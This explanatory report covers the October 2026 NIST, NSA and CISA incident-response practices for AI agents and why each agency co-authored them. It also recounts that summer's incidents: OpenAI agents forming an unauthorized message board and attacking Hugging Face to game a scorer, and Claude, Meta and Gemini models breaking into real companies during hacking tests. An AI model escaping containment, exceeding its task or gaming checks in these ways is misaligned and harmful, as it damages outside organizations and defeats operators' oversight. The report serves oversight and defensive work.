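# Why the NSA and CISA Joined NIST's October 2026 Practices on AI Control Incidents

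## What did the three agencies publish in October 2026?

On October 16, 2026, three US government agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The document, *Key Practices* for short, covers AI agents, which are AI models with software and tools that let them take actions toward a goal, such as running programs, sending messages or searching a network. Agents sometimes do things that nobody told them to do. For example, an agent under test may get out of the closed computer system its developer placed it in, or log in to a stranger's machine. The agencies call a serious event of this kind a "control incident". *Key Practices* describes how a developer should prepare for, notice, stop, recover from and report one.

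Three bodies signed as authors. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, including those for AI. The Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. CISA signed as a whole agency, with no division named.

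Reporters described the three agencies' roles differently. The summary of Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes CISA and the NSA as leading. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, writes that NIST and CISA released the document "in collaboration with" the NSA's center. Neither gives a basis for the distinction. The agencies themselves say that all three "authored" the document, and they list NIST's center first.

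The first page carries two cybersecurity labels, the heading "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and the mark TLP:CLEAR. The mark comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to show how widely a document may be shared, and "Clear" means that anyone may pass it on. The text is version 1.0, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. They also list areas for future work, including a way to score an incident's severity.

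The practices are voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA write mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers, the organizations that put a finished agent to work. In describing the main group, Hale stresses models that a developer has not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. In an October 20 press release, the NSA (2026) urged every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices, and singled out the people who protect national security systems in the Department of War and at its contractors. The advice fits the narrower audience better. For example, one step is to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and an office that only rents access to a chatbot can do little to apply it.

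Although the document is voluntary, Johnson described it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on protecting the environments where developers test AI models. It came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from such environments and hacked real organizations.

### "Super intelligence" means AI

The US administration uses "Super Intelligence", the term in the title, to mean artificial intelligence of any strength. In the technology industry, "superintelligence", normally one word, refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

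On September 29, 2026, seventeen days before the agencies published Key Practices, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes, regulations, contracts and papers that the agencies had already issued keep the old term. The order uses US law's existing definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition would include a spam filter.

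An "SI agent" in the document is therefore an AI agent, and the term does not require it to outperform humans. Key Practices indicates its focus on powerful systems by describing its readers as people who work with "highly capable" agents. The term may later gain a distinct meaning, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

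Meanwhile, both terms are in use, sometimes on the same page. Giella found a State Department page that announces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST's records of its May 14, 2026 workshop also use both terms. Nelson (2026), a NIST computer scientist, presented *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* there, but when NIST announced its report on the workshop in November, it titled the bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Anyone looking for the background to Key Practices has to search for both terms.

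### Control incidents and near-misses

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to repair faults in a copy of its billing program overnight. The company is the operator, the organization that runs the agent and sets its task and limits. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where developers train or test agents, and the company has told it to touch only the copied program. The agent finds an internet connection that an engineer forgot to close, uses it to reach another firm's server, logs in with a password from an old file, and downloads a finished repair.

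The company has had a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures the operator uses to keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If a hacker had planted text on a web page telling the agent to log in to that server, a trick called prompt injection, the agencies would count the login as instructed.

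An incident can occur without affecting anyone outside the company. If the agent had stayed in the sandbox but switched off the log of its own actions, the company could still have had a control incident, because its staff use that log to oversee the agent.

Suppose instead that the engineer remembers the open connection at midnight and closes it before the agent finds it. This is a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Near-misses matter to the agencies because they can expose a gap in the controls before an incident occurs.

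Other accounts of the document use looser words for the same events. The NSA described control incidents to the public as significant actions by agents, with effects in the real world, that lie "outside of the user's intent". It gave three examples of the harm:

- an agent bypasses restrictions and interacts with systems or tools it has no permission to use;
- an agent moves sensitive data to a place where the data should not be;
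- an agent finds a vulnerability and exploits it to gain access.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the word "rogue", which suggests a motive. The agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't require one; it depends on who gave the instruction and which limits failed. Johnson writes of sandbox "escapes", which are only one kind of control incident.

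### Five stages and ten practices

The company's handling of its overnight login is an example of incident response, the organized work of preparing for and handling incidents. The term is old in cybersecurity, and Nelson traces NIST's guidance on it back to 1991. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work into five stages: Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report.

The company with the billing program would prepare by giving the agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to approved addresses, and holding drills. To detect incidents, it would monitor the agent and check that the monitoring works. Once the staff saw the login, they would respond by saving the records, working out what happened, and shutting the agent down. Recovery, in this document, means checking that the sandbox now holds before the agent runs again. Finally, the company would tell the other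 firm, the government, and the public.

| Stage | Practice |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls |
| Prepare | 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity |
| Detect | 4. Test the monitors and secure them, so that staff can rely on them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain, and analyze evidence |
| Respond | 6. Curb unwanted activity and shut it down |
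| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties |
| Report | 9. Notify government |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly |

The practices are divided into numbered steps, and the first practice has ten. Some steps are routine for a careful IT department. Others are specific to agents. Developers should design their defenses assuming that an agent will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration. They should also use computing infrastructure only once where possible, so that one agent cannot leave anything behind for the next. In the second practice, developers set up a channel for outsiders to report finding an agent in their own systems.

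Johnson highlighted several other recommendations. Developers should work with independent outside auditors and should not rely solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the model under test. Executives should be told the risks and then personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

"Report" has a broader meaning in the October document than it does elsewhere. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The last stage of the October document includes both, along with the message to whoever the agent has harmed.

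### A security document without an attacker

NIST's center was the obvious author for voluntary guidance on AI. The NSA and CISA were not obvious authors, because they are security agencies whose public advice is usually about who is breaking in, how they do it, and how to keep them out. Key Practices concerns control incidents, which by definition are not caused by an attacker. If an adversary directed the agent, its action was instructed, and the agencies do not treat an instructed action as the primary cause of a control incident.

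In the October document, the AI agent is the source of the incident. Five months earlier, at the May workshop, Nelson described NIST's incident-response guidance as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. Under the working definition used by both NIST and a CISA playbook, an AI system counted as a "victim or target".

The break was only partial. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended that workshop, and NIST's summary of the workshop report covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from unintended actions. NIST now also plans to update its cybersecurity guide to incident response. When an agent breaks into another firm's server, that firm has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whatever the cause. In their introduction, NIST, NSA and CISA write that these incidents show the importance of traditional cybersecurity but also raise new problems, which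 they attribute mainly to the agents' ability to act and their skill at hacking.

NIST writes cybersecurity guidance too, and it produced both of the existing guides that the agencies name as examples of what they built on, the Cybersecurity Framework and the incident-response guide SP 800-61r3. The security language in the text is therefore not enough to show why two security agencies joined NIST's center as authors, or how the tradition of cybersecurity incident response influenced the text.

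## What had AI agents done by October 2026, and how did the White House react?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organizations. In each case, someone had given the model a hacking exercise in an environment the developer believed was closed, but the model reached the public internet and continued the exercise there.

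Security professionals call this type of exercise "capture the flag". A tester hides secret information, the flag, on a computer, and the player must break in and retrieve it. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a new model can hack. They leave off some of the safeguards used in their public products, because they can learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. The sandbox then has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would otherwise prevent.

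| Developer | Date of the breach | Organizations affected | How the developer learned of it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | An internal alert on July 19, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | July 21 |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organizations | A search of its own test records on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
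| Meta | Before August 5 | One unnamed company | Testing firm says labs had notice in late July | August 5 |
| Google | May | Three companies | Testing firm says labs had notice in late July | September 18 |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, announced that it had caught an intruder in its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system ran from beginning to end over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose AI had carried it out.

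When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Few incident responders had faced this problem before. The staff finished the analysis with a freely downloadable model on the company's own computers.

The intruder was a large group of OpenAI's agents. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know this when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. On July 20, investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the public the next day, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

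OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on August 26 with a dated account that summarizes a longer technical report. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. The agents improvised a message board without OpenAI's authorization, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there during the incident came from those 198. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

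At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the events did not affect its own products or customer data.

Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face changed over the summer. In July OpenAI wrote that they had gone there to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They disagreed with OpenAI about the motive, telling Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest.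 OpenAI's August account is close to this explanation. According to that account, OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that worried the agents, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They had the affected service rebuilt, and testing resumed. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, nine days before OpenAI identified them as its own. In a passage that Forlini quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini also noted that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot fully judge how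 far the agents departed from their task.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs, and promised more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and one testing firm

The other three developers all used Irregular, an independent company that runs cybersecurity tests on AI models. Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been.

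On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to search the records of past ones for signs that its Claude models had been online. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. It had reached two of the three organizations by then, and neither of them had noticed an intrusion.

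In all three incidents, Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the system as real in every run, and it did not stop.
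- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

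Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and setup around a model. The false instructions support that view, because a model told that everything it can reach is part of a game has some reason to treat a real server as part of it. This excuses Opus 4.7 less, because it had worked out that the company was real. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's conduct also fell short. It sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's decision to stop, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish one.

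Closing the connection would not have dealt with every case. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On August 5, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another organization's service. In a letter of August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the task as capture the flag, and questioned Meta's safeguards and its rules for authorizing tests with reduced protections. Sources told the news site The Information that the model had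 altered the victim's internal environment, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Meta said that it was still investigating, and its public statement was much less detailed than the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Reuters story gives neither the date of the breach nor the name of the victim.

Google came last, confirming on September 18 a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The exercise again involved a fictional company with a real company's name (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini used basic methods, such as guessing passwords. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model mistook the three websites for part of its test and stopped in each case when it recognized that the company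 was real. She said in a statement that Google had made sure the three companies knew (The Straits Times, 2026, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). The model reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Irregular said all the labs involved had been notified of the problem in late July and it had since fixed every known fault on its side. The labs may share the blame. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas of how the tests would run.

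In all four cases, AI models intruded on other companies' systems, and many news stories called the cases "escapes". Irregular objected to the word in Meta's case, with some reason, because the models in its tests used a connection that people had left open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI therefore needed barriers that would hold against a capable attacker on the inside, while Irregular and its customers could have prevented much of the trouble by checking the connections before each test.

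### How many other cases were there?

The four disclosures may be a small part of the total. In an October 16 article, Johnson reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had occurred over the summer. Johnson did not name the researchers or explain how they arrived at that figure.

Anthropic's search is the closest thing to a count, and it points to a much lower number, with six of 141,006 runs leading to a break-in. But Anthropic searched only cybersecurity tests, and agents do many other kinds of work during training and evaluation. In October it disclosed further unintended actions by models under test, including visa applications that one model submitted to a live government website. OpenAI said in late July that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials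 on other public services, and that none approached the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale.

Any total also depends on how incidents are counted. Counting by victim makes the Hugging Face attack one incident, while counting by participating agent makes it about 700. The records are also hard to check. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there was too much data for people to read.

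Cybersecurity specialists disagreed with some AI executives about what the breaches meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one at Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called this "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how such a swarm would break in, persist, or evade the police. Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, said that companies could monitor their agents, restrict what they may do, and detect unusual behavior, with some loss of speed and capability.

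Much of what happened that summer supports Hartman's argument, since weak passwords, exposed credentials and an unchecked internet connection are old problems with known remedies. The argument fits the OpenAI case less well, because those agents found previously unknown flaws and pooled their discoveries. Several of the specialists also criticized the federal government for not being involved.

### The White House response, August to October

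The White House was already talking to the developers when the disclosures began to accumulate. In early August it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss a new voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Claims Journal reported that officials told developers the framework would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. Meanwhile, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach.

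On October 4, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in a post on Truth Social. Its job is to address the security risks of AI while keeping the United States competitive, and to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The plan did not include CISA, which Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, described the next day as "nowhere to be seen".

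In its first demand, the Force told developers to disclose any incident immediately and repair the damage quickly, Axios reported on October 9. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) places this demand just after Anthropic's latest admissions.

The summer's disclosures varied widely in how closely they met that demand. OpenAI went public one day after it traced the attack to its own agents, and Anthropic six days after it identified its three incidents. Meta took a week or two from Irregular's late-July notice. Google took about seven weeks, and confirmed its case only after a newspaper had reported it. Anthropic and Google, though, took longer to notice incidents than to disclose them. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and Google's for about two. An order to disclose immediately cannot shorten the time before a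 company notices an incident, which depends on whether developers monitor their agents.

The demand also left open whom a developer should tell, and how. The Force took this up at its first formal meeting, which Semafor reported on October 15. It assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for AI labs to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents.

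NIST's center, the NSA and CISA published Key Practices the next day, October 16. They can hardly have written it in response to the meeting, given its length and the workshop NIST had held in May. Hoefer points out that Key Practices covers only control incidents, while the Force is concerned with many kinds of incident, including jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. CISA, which the president had left out of the Force twelve days earlier, had now helped write the government's advice on control incidents.

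## What do the NSA's center and CISA do that NIST's center does not?

NIST's center tests AI models and works with the companies that build them to write voluntary standards. The NSA's center uses intelligence about foreign hackers to advise the people who protect military and classified systems. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies that run essential services defend their networks and recover from break-ins. None of the three can order an AI developer to follow Key Practices.

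Suppose again that a company's agent leaves its sandbox and logs in to another firm's server. NIST's center could test the model to learn how well it hacks, if the developer agreed. If the other firm made parts for fighter jets, it might already receive free security services from the NSA. If the server belonged to a city's water utility, the utility could ask CISA to help find out what the agent had accessed.

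### NIST's center tests models by agreement

NIST's center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, with an initial budget of $10 million. In August 2024 it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it and its British counterpart later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

NIST's center has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute was continuing its "core mission under a new name". The second change, to CAISSI, followed the president's preference for "super intelligence". NIST still used the name CAISI when it assessed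 GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, but the center was signing as CAISSI by October 16.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign rules it considers burdensome.

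Much of the center's recent work fits this description. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. It has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. It also has an arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to evaluate AI models that federal agencies may use. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

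NIST's center relies on developers' cooperation because NIST is not a regulator, and a developer can decline a test or ignore a guideline without breaking any rule. The center does have a working relationship with the companies whose agents broke out over the summer, and its staff know how to evaluate models. Its duties include coordinating with the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community, so working with CISA and the NSA was already part of its job.

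### The NSA's center grew out of a concern about foreign spies

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that the center would combine the agency's AI and security activities. Nakasone said that foreign adversaries had spent decades stealing American intellectual property and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it".

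Nakasone described AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The NSA still uses nearly the same words on the center's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Tampered training data could make a system learn the wrong thing, and a system that leaked secrets would be revealing the wrong thing. "Doing the wrong thing" could describe a control incident, but the NSA's next sentence defines the work more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage".

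Congress also had attackers in mind when it wrote the center into law in December 2024. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) picked out two roles in the bill, which were guidance against tampering by adversaries and the secure use of AI in national security systems. The enacted text, U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, part of the annual defense law, gives the center three functions:

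- to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for studying or manipulating an AI system in order to undermine its security or that of a neighboring system;
- to promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and defense contractors;
- to perform any other functions that the NSA's director considers appropriate.

The first function does not fit control incidents, because they involve no adversary trying to undermine the system. The second fits better, since a contractor cannot adopt an agent securely if the agent may leave its sandbox. The third would cover nearly anything. The law therefore allows the center to advise on control incidents, although Congress did not mention them.

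The NSA's center usually serves a narrower audience than the AI industry. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has contracts with the Department of War or access to its non-public information. An official told SC Magazine for *NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency's public profile* that the law largely restricts the NSA's cybersecurity work to contractors and national security systems, which are the government computers that handle classified information or support intelligence, military command and weapons. The NSA is both a military support agency and a member of the intelligence community.

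The NSA collects intelligence on what foreign hackers can do and which systems they are trying to enter. It can use these classified findings to decide what public advice to give, whereas NIST's center leads only unclassified evaluations. The intelligence is less directly relevant to an agent that misbehaves without foreign help, although it may help defenders anticipate the techniques a skilled agent would use.

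The AI center's place in the NSA may change. In September 2026 the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, started replacing the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the new structure should be fully working by January and that the future of the Collaboration Center, which included the AI center, was unclear. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, expected the changes to begin in October. On December 2 the NSA's website still listed the AI center under the Collaboration Center.

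The 2024 law makes the AI center hard to abolish in the reorganization. The director cannot do so until December 2027, three years after enactment, and must send Congress's intelligence committees a report explaining the decision at least six months beforehand.

### CISA helps the victims, with a smaller staff

Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect the networks of civilian federal agencies and help protect critical infrastructure. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, so CISA spends a lot of its time persuading and helping organizations it does not control.

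Unlike NIST's center, CISA has people who work on live incidents. Its specialists look for intruders in federal agencies' networks and, on request, help other victims remove intruders and restore their systems. Its regional staff know the utilities and local governments in their area. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could ask CISA for the same help as after any other break-in, even if it knew nothing about AI.

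CISA had fewer people for this work in 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the agency's workforce, had resigned or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine whether CISA could still do its job. They wrote that the public knew little about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it had lost.

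CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people. In September, around 250 candidates were waiting for security clearances, and Andersen gave priority to operational teams and regional staff, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. These employees help organizations directly. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that the agency was also setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry.

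But the administration's budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million in 2027, which could mean 900 more layoffs, Clark and Mannix (2026) reported in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. That is three times as many people as Andersen planned to hire. Congress sets the budget and may not accept the proposal, but until it decides, CISA cannot plan confidently around its new teams. CISA may be the agency best placed to help the victims of a control incident, but the cuts could leave it with too few people if many incidents happened at once.

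### Could any of them compel an AI developer?

No law gives any of the three the power to make a developer adopt Key Practices, submit a model for testing, or stop a training run. Their powers over other organizations vary:

| | NIST's center (CAISSI) | NSA's center (SISC) | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department, within NIST | Department of War, within the NSA | Department of Homeland Security |
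| Origin | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Center, 2023 | Act of Congress, 2018 |
| Main work | Testing AI models, writing voluntary guidelines | Advice on protecting AI systems, based on intelligence | Defending civilian networks, helping victims of hacks |
| Usual audience | AI developers and evaluators | Managers of national security systems, defense contractors | Civilian agencies, critical infrastructure companies |
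| Power over federal agencies | None | None of its own, but the NSA's director can issue binding directives for national security systems | Binding directives to civilian agencies |
| Power over private companies | None | None | Narrow powers to demand information |

Of the three agencies, CISA comes closest to having authority over AI companies. When hackers exploit a flaw in a common product, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect the product by a deadline, but it cannot order companies to do so. Since 2021 it has also been able to subpoena companies, mainly internet providers, for the contact details of organizations whose equipment has a dangerous flaw, so that it can warn them. CISA could subpoena an AI company that held such details, but it could not use this power to examine the company's sandboxes. In September, CISA was also finalizing a regulation that could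 require some companies to report incidents.

A 2022 presidential memorandum gives the NSA's director a similar power over the federal agencies that run national security systems, but the NSA's AI center does not have this power. The military can write security requirements into its contracts with AI companies, but those requirements bind only the companies that sign.

A purchasing decision can have a similar effect. If the General Services Administration declined to offer a model because it did poorly in an evaluation by NIST's center, the developer would lose government customers but could still build the model and sell it to everyone else.

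### Earlier joint guidance was mostly about attackers

The NSA and CISA often publish together. On December 2, 2026, they and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint statement about AI discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged companies to upgrade their systems quickly.

By early 2024 the NSA and CISA had co-written two international guides to AI security, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* and *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024, built on both and was the first guidance that the NSA's AI center led. CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. It carried the labels "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and TLP:CLEAR, as Key Practices does. It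 was for organizations that install and run AI systems built by others.

The threats in the 2024 guidance come from outside "malicious actors", who may steal a model's weights, feed the model harmful input or use it for their own purposes. The agencies recommended locking the weights in a protected store, requiring two people to approve access to them, and checking that nobody had tampered with the model. For a major incident, they wanted a way to cut off "all inbound connections". This would stop an outside attacker from connecting, but it would not block outbound connections like those OpenAI's agents made in July 2026.

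Some of the same advice would still help against an agent acting on its own. The agencies recommended running models in a sandbox, recording their inputs and outputs, and keeping unalterable copies of those records. An investigator needs a reliable record whether a hacker or the agent itself caused the damage.

In May 2025 the NSA (2025) also announced joint guidance on protecting the data that organizations use to train and operate AI. In December 2025 CISA, the NSA and others published a document on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines, according to the NSA's *Artificial Intelligence* news page.

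When the NSA's center released its first guidance in April 2024, the NSA (2024) said the center planned a series on AI security that would include incident response and recovery. Key Practices covers both, but for a kind of incident that the NSA did not mention in 2024.

### The May 2026 guidance covered agents that misbehave

On May 1, 2026, eleven weeks before Hugging Face announced its break-in, the NSA and CISA published advice on agents with the same four allied governments. NIST's center did not co-author this advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). By then, one of Anthropic's models had broken out of a test, but Anthropic did not find out until July.

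The guidance is for organizations that design, build, buy or run agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure. It says they should give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never broad access to important systems. It also tells them to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity programs "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, and that proven methods such as limiting access and monitoring still apply.

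It sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access. In the guidance's example, a company lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from a poor setup. For instance, a customer-support system may check an agent's permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later takes over one component can keep using the old permission, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
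- **Behaviour risks** are ways in which an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become open to exploitation.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One planning fault can make agents hand the same task back and forth until the system slows down. Other agents may then accept false results and pass them along.
- **Accountability risks** make it hard to find out what went wrong. If several agents together approve a mistaken payment, their long and scattered logs may not show which one made the error.

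The behaviour category is the precursor to Key Practices. The guidance divides it into four parts, three of which don't require an attacker. The first covers agents that pursue a goal in a way the developer did not intend. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose.

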